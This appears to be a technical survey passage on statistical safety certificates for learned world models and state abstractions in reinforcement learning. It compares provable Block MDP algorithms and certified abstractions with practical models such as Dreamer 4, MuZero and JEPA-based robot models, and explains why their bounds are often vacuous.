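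The deployed decoder has to meet the limit on ε_f only in safe states, so it needs less testing in unsafe ones. Once the robot enters an unsafe state, the event has happened, and later decoding errors can't change that. But whoever estimates the transition table must still recognize arrivals in unsafe states, or the model will understate the risk.

The safety labels may come from a learned classifier, which *When World Models Lie* (2026) notes is common in practice. The classifier's mistakes then need a separate term in the bound. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) derives a bound with such a term for models that simulate an outcome and then score it. The bound counts the simulation error H times but the average scoring error only once, because the model scores only the final outcome.

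### Expected reward and rare events

If an unsafe event gets a reward of 1 and all other outcomes get 0, the expected reward equals the event's probability. But the usual theorems only compare the returned policy's expected reward with the best policy's. If the best policy for a delivery task causes an accident in 30% of episodes, a policy whose expected reward on that task is within 0.01 of the best may be just as dangerous.

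An average also doesn't show how the losses are spread across episodes. A policy that falls short by 0.01 on average may lose 1% of its reward in every episode, or lose all of it in one episode out of 100 because of a crash.

The budget is much harder to meet for very rare events. If the tolerance is one in a million per episode instead of 1%, the two errors must sum to at most 2 × 10^−8 per step. With an equal split, certifying the decoder takes about 300 million labeled images per state, and estimating the transition with two outcomes takes about 3.5 × 10^15 tries. This kind of bound is therefore realistic for very rare events only if most transition probabilities are known in advance, for example from physics.

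### Which algorithms supply the terms

| What the budget needs | PCID | HOMER | MusIK and PCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder with an error bound for each state | Yes | Decoder without such a bound | No |
| Transition table with an error bound | Yes | No | No |
| Limit on undiscovered states | Yes, if η_min > 0 and γ > 0 | Yes, with a valid lower bound on η_min | Yes, for each state separately |
| Safety labels | No | No | No |

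The entries hold only under each algorithm's assumptions, including realizability. PCID supplies the most, but it needs the separation margin γ. MusIK and PCE don't need this margin. An engineer with extra sensors can run their policy covers to visit the states, record the true labels, and measure both ε_f and ε_p from these data. The decoder's error bound then comes from a test on labeled images and no longer depends on realizability.

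## Which methods attach certificates to learned abstractions?

The algorithms for Block MDPs derive an error bound from assumptions about the environment. Other methods train an abstraction with a neural network, without assuming that it has found the true states, and then measure its error on fresh data. If the training went badly, the measured error is large and the certificate is weak but still valid.

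### Auto-encoded MDPs

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, start with a policy already trained with ordinary deep reinforcement learning. They run it and use the data to train a variational autoencoder, whose codes of 9 to 16 bits serve as latent states. The method also learns transition probabilities between codes, and a "distilled" policy that imitates the original but chooses actions from the codes alone. The certificate covers only the distilled policy.

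The theory assumes an MDP that keeps returning to its start, as any episodic task does. A Block MDP over images would qualify. The user must also supply a function that marks real states as safe or unsafe. Some bits of the code store this label, so a safe state and an unsafe one never share a code. This prevents mergers like that of cracked and intact vials, provided the user's function detects cracks.

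The quality of the abstraction depends on the transition loss,

L_P = E[ TV( φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a) ) ],

where φ gives each real state its code, φP is the true distribution of the next code, P̄ is the model's prediction, and TV is the total variation distance. The average runs over the states and actions that the distilled policy encounters. Certified probabilities are discounted, meaning that an accident at step t counts as γ^t for some γ below 1. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the real and modeled probabilities then differ, on average over the visited states, by at most

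γL_P / (1 − γ).

The factor γ/(1 − γ) is the sum γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which has one term for each step's error, much like the error budget. For γ = 0.99, the factor is 99.

The loss L_P replaces both the decoding error and the transition error in that budget. The encoder can't misidentify a true latent state, because its code is the latent state by definition. If the encoder groups real states badly, the model predicts the next code badly and L_P rises. An engineer can therefore measure the abstraction's error without labeled latent states.

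To estimate L_P, the engineer runs the distilled policy for T steps and averages 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the code that actually came next at each step. If T ≥ ln(4/δ)/(2ε²), this average is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, that requires about 33,000 steps.

The average is only an upper bound on L_P, and it can be loose. Suppose an action has two outcomes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the model has learned them exactly. L_P is then zero, but the estimate converges to 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. Measuring L_P would require drawing many next states from the same real state, which is possible in a simulator that can return to a saved state. In the experiments, the estimated transition loss was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6.

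### From CartPole data to a certified number

*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) trains the model directly on the transition loss instead of a substitute for it. This made distillation up to ten times faster and avoided a common failure of the earlier method, in which the encoder gives every state the same code.

One of their tasks is CartPole, a simulation in which a cart has to balance a pole. Its state consists of four numbers. The path from data to certificate has five steps:

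1. Train a policy with deep Q-learning.
2. Over 120,000 steps, train an autoencoder with 512 codes and distill the policy.
3. Run the distilled policy and estimate an upper bound on L_P. The result is 0.40.
4. Compute the discounted probability that the cart or the pole leaves its safe range before the episode ends, using the 512-state model. The result is 0.032.
5. Bound the difference between the model and the real task. For γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 × 0.40, or about 39.6.

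The certificate therefore guarantees that the real value is within 39.6 of 0.032. Since it has to lie between 0 and 1 anyway, this is no information at all. The same calculation gives equally empty bounds for the other four tasks:

| Task | Numbers in the state | Latent states | Bound on L_P | Failure value in the model | Permitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 512 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 39.6 |
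| MountainCar | 2 | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0 | 37.8 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 64.3 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 53.4 |

L_P would have to be about 0.0001 to reduce the difference to 0.01. By the formula for T, confirming with 95% confidence that L_P is this small would take almost 900 million steps, even if the measured average were only half that value.

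Discounting also makes late failures look less likely. A failure at step 200 counts only 0.13 times as much as an immediate one, so a value of 0.032 could mean that 3% of episodes fail immediately or that 24% fail at step 200.

The loss on CartPole is large because many real states share a code but move to different codes, so the current code doesn't determine the next one. Slack in the estimator doesn't explain it, because the cart and pole move deterministically, and in that case the estimate equals L_P.

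Using more codes may not reduce the loss. Suppose an object moves 0.25 meters to the right at every step, and the codes divide its path into cells one meter wide. The object leaves its cell in a quarter of the steps, so the best model has a loss of 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375. If the cells are 0.1 meters wide, the object lands two or three cells ahead with equal probability, and the loss rises to 0.5. Total variation distance counts landing in a neighboring cell as a complete miss, although a neighboring cell may be almost as good for predicting accidents.

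The empty bound is thus weak evidence that the CartPole model is bad. In a direct comparison, the distilled policy's discounted return differed by 3.7 between the real task and the model, with rewards scaled to limit returns to 50. The model's estimate is moderately accurate, but this comparison covers only one average and gives no guarantee about accidents.

### Combining several learned policies

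In a long task, rewards can be too rare for deep reinforcement learning to find. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, divide such a task into rooms. They train one latent policy for each direction in which the agent can leave a room, and learn the abstraction at the same time. A planner then chooses the best direction in each room by solving a small MDP whose transition probabilities are the success values of the latent policies.

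The experiments used a grid world with rooms of 20 by 20 cells, where adversaries chase the agent. Four policies were enough for all rooms because the rooms have similar layouts. With nine rooms, one life and 11 adversaries, the combined controller reached its goal in about 55% of runs, while ordinary deep Q-learning didn't learn the task.

The guarantee is weaker than for a single policy. Estimated transition losses (L_P) were between 0.48 and 0.78. The theorem multiplies L_P by the average episode length and divides it by 1 − γ to bound the value from the start of the task, rather than on average over visited states. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 100 steps, the result is 10,000 L_P.

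Combining rooms adds another factor, because the planner may send the agent into a room through a different entrance from the one most common in training. In the theorem, this factor is the largest ratio between the entrance probabilities in training and in use, raised to the power of the number of states. If the probabilities differ by 1% and there are 1,000 states, the factor is about 21,000.

The discounted values that Delgrange and colleagues report don't support their description of the observed values as close to the model's predictions. With nine rooms and three lives, the model predicted 0.43 and the average over 30 runs was 0.01. With one life, the figures were 0.14 and 0.075. The model overestimated the value in every configuration they list, and for a safety certificate, overestimating is more dangerous than underestimating.

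### One policy, nearby policies and all policies

A learned model can have a small transition loss under one policy and still be seriously wrong under another. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which the encoder merges two states. The agent reaches the first in, say, 99% of episodes and the second in 1%. A certain action gives a reward of 2 in the first state and −200 in the second. The current policy almost never takes this action, so the two states look alike in its data. If the agent discovers the reward of 2 and starts taking the action every time, its average return becomes negative.

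Their theorem extends the certificate to policies close to the one that collected the data. The new policy may increase the probability of any action only by a factor below 1/γ, which allows an increase of about 1% for γ = 0.99. The bound limits the difference in returns, not in accident probabilities, and it grows quickly. With a discrete latent space, episodes of 100 steps and a policy change of 0.5%, it is about four million times the product of the transition loss and the largest reward.

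The practical algorithm discourages larger policy changes but doesn't forbid them. It learned from pixels on 57 Atari games and did better overall than PPO and an earlier method that trained its world model with similar losses. So learning an abstraction with these losses doesn't have to reduce performance, even if the bound is too large to be useful.

Certifying every policy requires an interval model, which gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. A probabilistic model checker then computes the highest risk that any policy can cause with any probabilities in these ranges. For example, after 10,000 tries of an action without an accident, the 95% range for its accident probability is 0 to 0.0003. If a policy takes this action 50 times in an episode, the checker computes a risk of at most 1.5%. Kueffner and colleagues' confidence sequences can provide ranges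 that remain valid however often the engineer updates them.

These ranges account for limited data, but not for a bad abstraction. Suppose a latent state merges a dry floor with a wet one, and braking never fails on the dry floor but fails 10% of the time on the wet one. If 1% of the visits in the data are to the wet floor, the observed failure rate is 0.1%, and more data will narrow the range around that figure. But a policy that enters the room only after cleaning, when the floor is wet, will fail 10% of the time. To cover all policies, the range has to include 10%, but the engineer can't learn this from counts of merged states.

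In a Block MDP with the right decoder, every image of a latent state has the same transition probabilities, so this problem doesn't arise. An engineer could turn the transition counts from a policy cover into probability ranges for a model checker, then add the rest of the error budget. None of the certificates in this section comes from a Block MDP algorithm, though the two approaches combine well.

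### Certificates for a neural camera system

Engineers often know how a vehicle moves and need to learn only how its camera and neural network respond to each physical state. They can then keep the known equations of motion and certify the learned part separately.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) studies a neural network controller that steers an aircraft along a runway from camera images. The paper replaces the camera with a learned generator that turns the aircraft's state, plus a few numbers for other visual variation, into an image. The generator and controller together form one network with few inputs, which existing verification tools can analyze. The paper proves that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from a large region of starting states.

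This proof covers every image the generator can produce and no others, so it doesn't apply to a wet runway if the generator never draws one. The study proposes a recall score that helps engineers choose a better generator but doesn't bound how much the generator leaves out. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method can model the full range of images a system may encounter in the real world.

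A perception contract specifies, for each true state, a set of values that the perception system might report, without generating images. The engineer then proves that the vehicle stays safe whichever of these values the system reports at each step. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) extends the method from lane keeping, which has 3 state variables, to landing an aircraft, which has 6, and flying a drone through gates, which has 12. Its algorithm uses data and the safety requirement to refine the contract, and identifies the conditions under which the proof works. It also found conditions that might make the system unsafe, such as a low sun.

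The proof holds if the real perception system obeys the contract, but someone has to establish that it does. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains that engineers check this only on data, because the perception system and its dependence on the environment are too complex to analyze. Its method uses contracts while the system is running to infer which true states are consistent with the observation, then acts as if the riskiest of them were real. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) similarly learns a map from each reported value to its possible error, so that the controller can allow for that error.

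A confusion matrix is less pessimistic than a contract because it uses probabilities. Its rows are true states, its columns are reported states, and its entries give how often each true state leads to each report. Peper and colleagues' method uses such error rates and assumes a new disturbance at every step, which can greatly affect the calculated risk. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle 1% of the time, and a robot advances only after three reports of a clear path. If the errors are independent, all three reports are wrong once in a million attempts. If glare causes the error and lasts for all three reports, they are all wrong once in a hundred. A contract doesn't need independence because its proof covers the worst report the contract allows at every step.

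Conformal prediction can also bound perception error. A single bound for all states has to be loose enough to cover the most difficult ones. For example, a car's position estimate might be accurate to within 0.1 meters on an open road but only to within a meter at a tunnel exit. With a one-meter bound everywhere, an engineer may be unable to prove that the car stays in its lane even on the open road. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lets the bound vary with the state, whereas earlier methods let it vary with time. On a simulated car that has to climb a hill, this gave tighter safety guarantees than the best previous method. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to keep pessimistic bounds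 from accumulating as much over time.

The standard conformal method needs at least 4,999 held-out errors to stay within the error budget of 0.0002 per step. If the engineer sets separate limits for 20 regions of the state space, the method needs at least that many for each region.

### The hope for guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this kind of verification to powerful AI systems in general. Their "guaranteed safe AI" approach has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the model. Critics doubt that anyone can learn a good enough model of the physical world.

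The proposal can use an inexact model, as long as the abstraction's ranges include what the real world does. The ranges can be wide wherever safety doesn't depend on them. In the landing contracts, for example, the engineers didn't have to predict every image of a runway, and when they found that a low sun might break the guarantee, they could test or avoid that condition. A certificate for all policies would also suit a system that keeps learning.

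The world model can also be a program rather than an opaque set of codes. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes having a language model write this program for a model checker and revise it when the checker finds a problem. Delgrange calls current estimates of abstraction error "conservative and often static" because they assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. The paper proposes updating these estimates as the agent collects data, so that the verifier can withhold approval in parts of the environment the agent has barely explored.

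Critics can object that a proof about a program doesn't cover what the program leaves out. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot that discovers a rarely used shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because no forklift appeared there in the data. Withholding approval helps only if the encoder gives the shortcut a different code from familiar corridors.

A capable planner makes such gaps more dangerous because it searches for the policy that looks best in the model. Delgrange and colleagues illustrate this with a region with little data, where the model predicts a reward of 20 but the true reward is negative. The best policy in the model goes straight to that region, so a random error that would rarely affect the old policy affects the new one every time.

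The evidence so far favors the critics for abstractions that a network learns from scratch. The certificate for CartPole was empty even though the task has only four state variables and a simulator that can supply unlimited data. Part of the problem is a distance measure that treats near misses as complete misses. A better measure may help, but it wouldn't supply data about forklifts that never appeared. The proposal is more convincing where the dynamics are known, the learned part is limited to perception, and the operator can restrict the conditions of use. A much broader claim would need a certificate that gives a useful number for an abstraction learned from real camera images and holds for policies that nobody has trained yet, and none of the studies above provides one.

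## Why do practical world models not come with these guarantees?

Agents built with learned world models, which predict the effects of an agent's actions, now control real robot arms and play Minecraft from raw pixels. No algorithm for Block MDPs has come close to handling tasks like these. World-model developers measure the agents' average performance but prove almost nothing about the models' latent states.

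### How the leading models form their states

Dreamer is a family of agents that practise inside a world model. *DreamTest* (2026) explains that the state in earlier versions combines a recurrent summary of the past with a random latent variable. During training, one network infers this variable from the current observation, and another learns to predict it without that observation. The second network can then generate imagined episodes by itself. The model also has to reconstruct each image from its state. In Dreamer 2 and 3 the latent variable is discrete, but it has 32 components with 32 values each. This gives about 10^48 possible values, far too many for any bound that grows with the number of states to be useful.

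*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, whose world model has two networks. One learns to fill in missing patches of video frames and compresses each frame into continuous vectors. The other turns random noise into the next frame's vectors, given the player's actions and the last 9.6 seconds of video. Dreamer 4 was trained on 2,541 hours of human Minecraft play, and the agent then practised only in generated episodes. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning from recordings alone, a task that takes an experienced player about 24,000 actions. It succeeded in 0.7% of 1,000 one-hour episodes.

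Misra and colleagues found that autoencoders may store a coin flip instead of the state, and world models that use reconstruction have the same weakness. Reconstructing pixels can make an agent focus on visual detail irrelevant to its task. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) therefore presents Dreamer-CDP, which doesn't reconstruct them. Earlier methods without reconstruction had consistently done worse on difficult benchmarks.

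DeepMind's MuZero (2020) never predicts observations. One network turns recent observations into a hidden state, a second predicts the next hidden state and the reward for an action, and a third predicts the value and the best move. Training compares only the predicted rewards, values and moves with those from actual play and search. Researchers call such a model value-equivalent. It may merge any states that agree on these three predictions, so if the reward doesn't penalize a cracked vial, nothing in training requires the model to represent the crack.

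TD-MPC2 (2024) adds a loss for predicting the next latent vector. A single 317-million-parameter model learned 80 simulated control tasks. MrQ (2025), which Song and colleagues used for reinforcement learning on walking robots, also learns its features by predicting rewards and latent vectors.

Joint-embedding models predict latent vectors without needing a reward. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and predicting the vectors of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on 62 hours of robot recordings that included the robots' actions. To plan, a program searches for the actions whose predicted outcome lies closest to the vector of a goal image. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and moved objects this way, although the training data included nothing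 from either one.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) enlarged the predictor from 300 million to 8 billion parameters and trained it on 6,692 hours of action data from 12 kinds of robot. On a real arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts.

Smaller joint-embedding models have also improved quickly. In January 2026, *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) described their planning performance as "promising yet still limited". By October, *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reported a rise from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, using one model that both predicts latent states and proposes actions. The same month, AMI Labs released H-JEPA, which plans at several levels of detail. According to *世界模型* (科技日报 [Science and Technology Daily], 2026), H-JEPA raised planning success in a simulated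 maze from 18% to 73%.

The table compares these models with two of the provable algorithms.

| Method | Latent state | Decoded from | Source of data | Training objective | Proved | Hardest task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOMER | Discrete | One image | Own policy cover | Tell real transitions from fake ones | Policy cover | Lock with 100 levels |
| MusIK | Discrete | One image | Own policy cover | Predict an earlier action and roll-out | Policy cover | Lock with 100 levels |
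| Dreamer 4 | Continuous | 9.6 seconds of video | Human play | Reconstruct frames, predict latent vectors | Nothing | Diamonds in Minecraft, rarely |
| MuZero | Continuous | Recent observations | Own play with search | Predict reward, value and move | Nothing | Go, chess, Atari games |
| TD-MPC2 | Continuous | Current state or a few frames | Own trials with planning | Predict latent vectors, reward and value | Nothing | 80 control tasks with one network |
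| RoboJEPA | Continuous | Recent frames | Robot recordings | Predict a frozen encoder's vectors | Nothing | Pick-and-place on a real arm |

"Nothing" refers to the trained model's states. Theorems exist about some of the objectives, under conditions that these tasks don't meet.

### When does self-prediction work?

Self-prediction means training a model to predict its own future latent vectors. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019) gave an early guarantee for it in *DeepMDP*. Let L_R be the average error of the predicted reward. Let L_P be the average Wasserstein distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next latent vector. This distance is the average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For a policy that acts on the latent vectors, the values in the model and in the real system differ, on average over the visited states,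 by at most

(L_R + γK L_P) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and K limits how quickly the model's value changes with the latent vector.

The certificates of Delgrange and colleagues have the same form, but the 2021 version uses total variation distance. Wasserstein distance penalizes near misses less, but the bound can still be too loose to be useful. Suppose the latent vector is a position in meters, predictions are off by one centimeter on average, and the value is an accident probability that changes by at most K = 1 per meter. With γ = 0.99 and no reward error, the bound is 0.99, barely below the largest possible error of 1. Near the top of a staircase, K is much larger because a few centimeters decide whether the robot falls.

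A small loss also doesn't show that the latent vectors are useful. Practitioners have to prevent collapse, where the encoder gives every image the same vector. A collapsed encoder makes L_P zero, and in a long combination lock L_R is nearly always zero too, because random actions rarely earn a reward.

V-JEPA 2 does so with two devices. It takes its prediction targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, and it uses a stop-gradient, which means that training never adjusts the target to make it easier to predict. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a stop-gradient can work in a linear model. Let each row of a matrix Φ be the vector for one state, let T be the transition matrix, and let P be the matrix that predicts the next vector. If all states are equally common, the prediction errors are

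E = ΦP − TΦ.

Suppose P is always the best predictor for the current Φ. The errors are then uncorrelated with the features, so ΦᵀE = 0. With the target TΦ held fixed, a small training step changes Φ in the direction −EPᵀ. Multiplying by Φᵀ gives −ΦᵀEPᵀ, which is also zero, so the matrix ΦᵀΦ, which determines the lengths of the features and the angles between them, never changes. Features that start out different therefore can't all become the same constant.

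Large networks don't satisfy these conditions exactly. Maes and colleagues point out that these devices don't in general minimize a well-defined objective and are still poorly understood in theory. Their own LeWorldModel penalizes collapse directly. It projects the latent vectors onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far each resulting one-dimensional distribution is from a Gaussian. If the latent vectors are all the same, that distance is large in every direction.

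These remedies prevent complete collapse but still let the encoder merge some distinct states. In the building with two wings, an encoder that keeps only the floor can predict the next floor perfectly from the current floor and the action. A Gaussian constraint forces the encoder to use its remaining dimensions, but it could use them to encode a steadily moving car outside the window instead of the wing. Methods of this kind all tend to encode predictable backgrounds.

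Amortila and colleagues note that practitioners use many representation objectives with varying success, and that theorists lack a framework for comparing them. Their own reduction without revealed states relies on self-prediction and strong assumptions.

### Ideas with counterparts in practice

Joint-embedding models often predict actions from pairs of images, which practitioners call inverse dynamics. MusIK and AC-State do this with images several steps apart, for the reasons explained earlier. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* that several action sequences can lead to the same final position, so the pair of images doesn't determine which one was taken. This ambiguity is a problem for a network that learns from human demonstrations and must output a single action sequence, but not for MusIK, which chooses its actions uniformly at random and learns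 the probability of each one.

Contrastive losses are a counterpart to HOMER's classifier, which tells real transitions from fake ones. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) cites work that combines contrastive learning with inverse dynamics so that a joint-embedding model needs no Gaussian constraint.

Theory and practice also partly agree about video. Misra and colleagues proved that video without actions can be useless when the background moves predictably. Dreamer 4 needs action labels, but not many. With labels for only 100 of its 2,541 hours of video, it achieved 85% of the fully labeled model's improvement on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another. V-JEPA 2 uses its action labels after freezing the encoder, so they can't restore anything the encoder has left out. The choice of encoder seems to matter a lot. Zholus and colleagues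 got predictable gains from larger predictors with the encoder of V-JEPA 2.1, but not with that of V-JEPA 2.

Practitioners have borrowed least from the theory of exploration. Dreamer 4, RoboJEPA and LeWorldModel learn from recordings. Maes and colleagues require these recordings to "sufficiently cover the environment dynamics", and PCID, HOMER and MusIK are designed to achieve this coverage. MuZero and TD-MPC2 collect their own data with some randomness in their actions, but neither is designed to reach every state.

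### Do trained models recover the true state?

Researchers can answer this when they know the true states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares sequence models with finite automata, which are machines that move between known states as they read symbols. If two sequences lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should identify some continuation that is possible after only one of them.

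The main example was taxi routes in New York, where the state is the current intersection and the destination. The models nearly always proposed legal turns, but those trained on efficient routes did poorly on both tests and often got lost after a forced detour. A map reconstructed from their routes contained streets that don't exist. A model trained on random walks did much better, which suggests that broad coverage of the states matters in practice too.

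Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test how a trained network learns a new task in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Their inductive-bias probe gives each true state a random label, 0 or 1, and trains the network further on a few labeled sequences. It then records the network's predictions for other sequences, and repeats the process with new labels. A network that uses the true state should treat sequences ending in the same state alike, and sequences ending in different states differently. The probe scores these two properties separately, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

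In one task, an agent moves along a line with five positions. Every network's top prediction was always a legal move, but a transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On the board game Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while a transformer without game training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Game training lowered the score for distinguishing states in all five kinds of network tested.

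The reason seems to be that the networks treat different boards alike when the legal next moves are the same. Such boards may still require different moves later.

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). When they trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its predictions followed a different meaningless formula in each of five samples of solar systems. Part of this failure may come from the data. The force on a light planet depends on the planet's mass, but the planet's path around the sun hardly does, so positions alone reveal little about this part of the state. The Othello result doesn't have this weakness, because the moves determine the board.

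Yan and colleagues froze the encoder of LeWorldModel, a robotics model trained on a simulated arm that moves cubes, and fitted small networks to predict physical quantities from its vectors. For the gripper's rotation, the correlation between predicted and true values was at most 0.11. Adding a loss for predicting the last action didn't help. Training the encoder to predict the robot's own joint and gripper readings instead raised the correlation to 0.98. These readings are usually available during training, much like the revealed states in Amortila and colleagues' reduction, but they describe the robot and not the objects around it.

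For video models, the best evidence comes from people playing inside them. In a test by Hafner and colleagues, a human player attempted 16 tasks, such as building a wall, in a Minecraft world generated by Dreamer 4, and completed 14. With the best earlier model, the player completed only 5, and after the player placed a few blocks, the model tended to add large structures that the player had never built. Even in Dreamer 4, items in the inventory sometimes changed over time. Anything out of view for more than 9.6 seconds is also missing from the frames the model uses to make its next prediction.

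### Are the bounds too pessimistic?

One explanation is that worst-case theory describes environments much harder than the ones people care about. In Minecraft, Dreamer 4 chooses at each step which of 23 keys to press and one of 121 mouse movements, which gives about 10^9 possible actions, and its memory is 192 frames long. Efroni and colleagues' bound for decoding a state from the last L observations contains the factor A^L, where A is the number of actions. With Dreamer 4's numbers, this factor is about 10^1,729. They proved that some environments require it, but Minecraft is evidently not one of them. The theorem treats all 10^9 actions as unrelated, whereas in Minecraft most keys have separate effects and similar mouse movements do similar things.

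Practitioners also have a better tool for predicting how much training they need. Zholus and colleagues fitted the curve

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

to the average prediction error of models with up to 2 billion parameters, where C is the amount of training computation and the other symbols on the right are fitted constants. It predicted the errors of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to within about 0.0006 on recordings from a real robot, where the errors themselves are above 0.2. No theorem for Block MDPs gives a developer anything as useful.

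In experiments, training the models to predict ten steps ahead from their own predictions, instead of two, also reduced compounding errors, and larger models became reliably better at reaching around an obstacle. The proofs for Block MDPs instead limit such errors by requiring very accurate decoders at every level.

But Dreamer 4 didn't solve the problem that the bounds describe. It didn't have to discover by trial and error that diamonds exist or how to reach them, because the recordings of human players already showed this. On the combination locks, which come without such recordings, PPO and DQN failed early and HOMER succeeded. The locks are artificial, but they suggest that the theory is right about what makes exploration hard, even if its bounds are far too large.

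### What average performance leaves out

The other explanation is that practical models succeed on average and leave rare states unmodeled. RoboJEPA's training objective almost guarantees this for rare outcomes, because its predictor is deterministic and minimizes absolute error. Suppose a push moves a cup safely in 99% of cases and knocks it off the table in 1%, and the earlier images don't show which will happen. The prediction with the lowest expected error is the median, which is the safe outcome. A planner that uses this model will never predict the fall, however much data or computation goes into training. LeWorldModel minimizes squared error instead, so its best prediction is the average, which is very close to the safe outcome.

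*VJEPA* (2026) describes existing joint-embedding world models as deterministic, and addresses this with a joint-embedding model that predicts a probability distribution over future latent states. Dreamer 4 doesn't have this defect, because it can generate different futures from different noise, but it can still only learn from what its recordings contain. If an event happens on average once in 10,000 hours of play, there is a 78% chance that it does not appear in 2,541 hours of recordings.

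A model can also have a low average error and still lack a whole ability. In Zholus and colleagues' simulated kitchen, the prediction error fell smoothly as they added computation. Yet no model could push an object toward its target until training reached about 10^22 arithmetic operations, a hundred times as many as the simplest arm movements required. A small object occupies little of the image, so a model can predict most of the scene well while getting the object wrong.

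Results outside the training conditions suggest the same. *Fast-JEPA* (Chen, 2026) reports an average success rate of 96.5% on four small control tasks, but 73.8% on a benchmark where conditions change in ways the training data didn't include. These averages measure ordinary failures, though, and we can learn little from them about events as rare as one in 10,000 episodes, which hardly anyone measures. On hard tasks, ordinary failures are also a more urgent problem than rare states for now, since the largest RoboJEPA model fails at 73% of its pick-and-place attempts.

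Some researchers have begun to train world models specifically to find failures. *DreamTest* changes Dreamer's recurrent model so that it starts from a chosen configuration of the environment and predicts whether a trained agent will fail there. A program can then search many configurations without running the real system, but the agent may still fail where the model predicts it won't.

The theorems about HOMER and MusIK depend on an agent that has deliberately tried every action in every state it could reach. Nobody has done this for Minecraft or a kitchen, so even a perfectly tight theorem of this kind would not apply to Dreamer 4 or RoboJEPA. Pessimistic bounds explain why theory didn't predict the success of these models, but not why the models lack guarantees.
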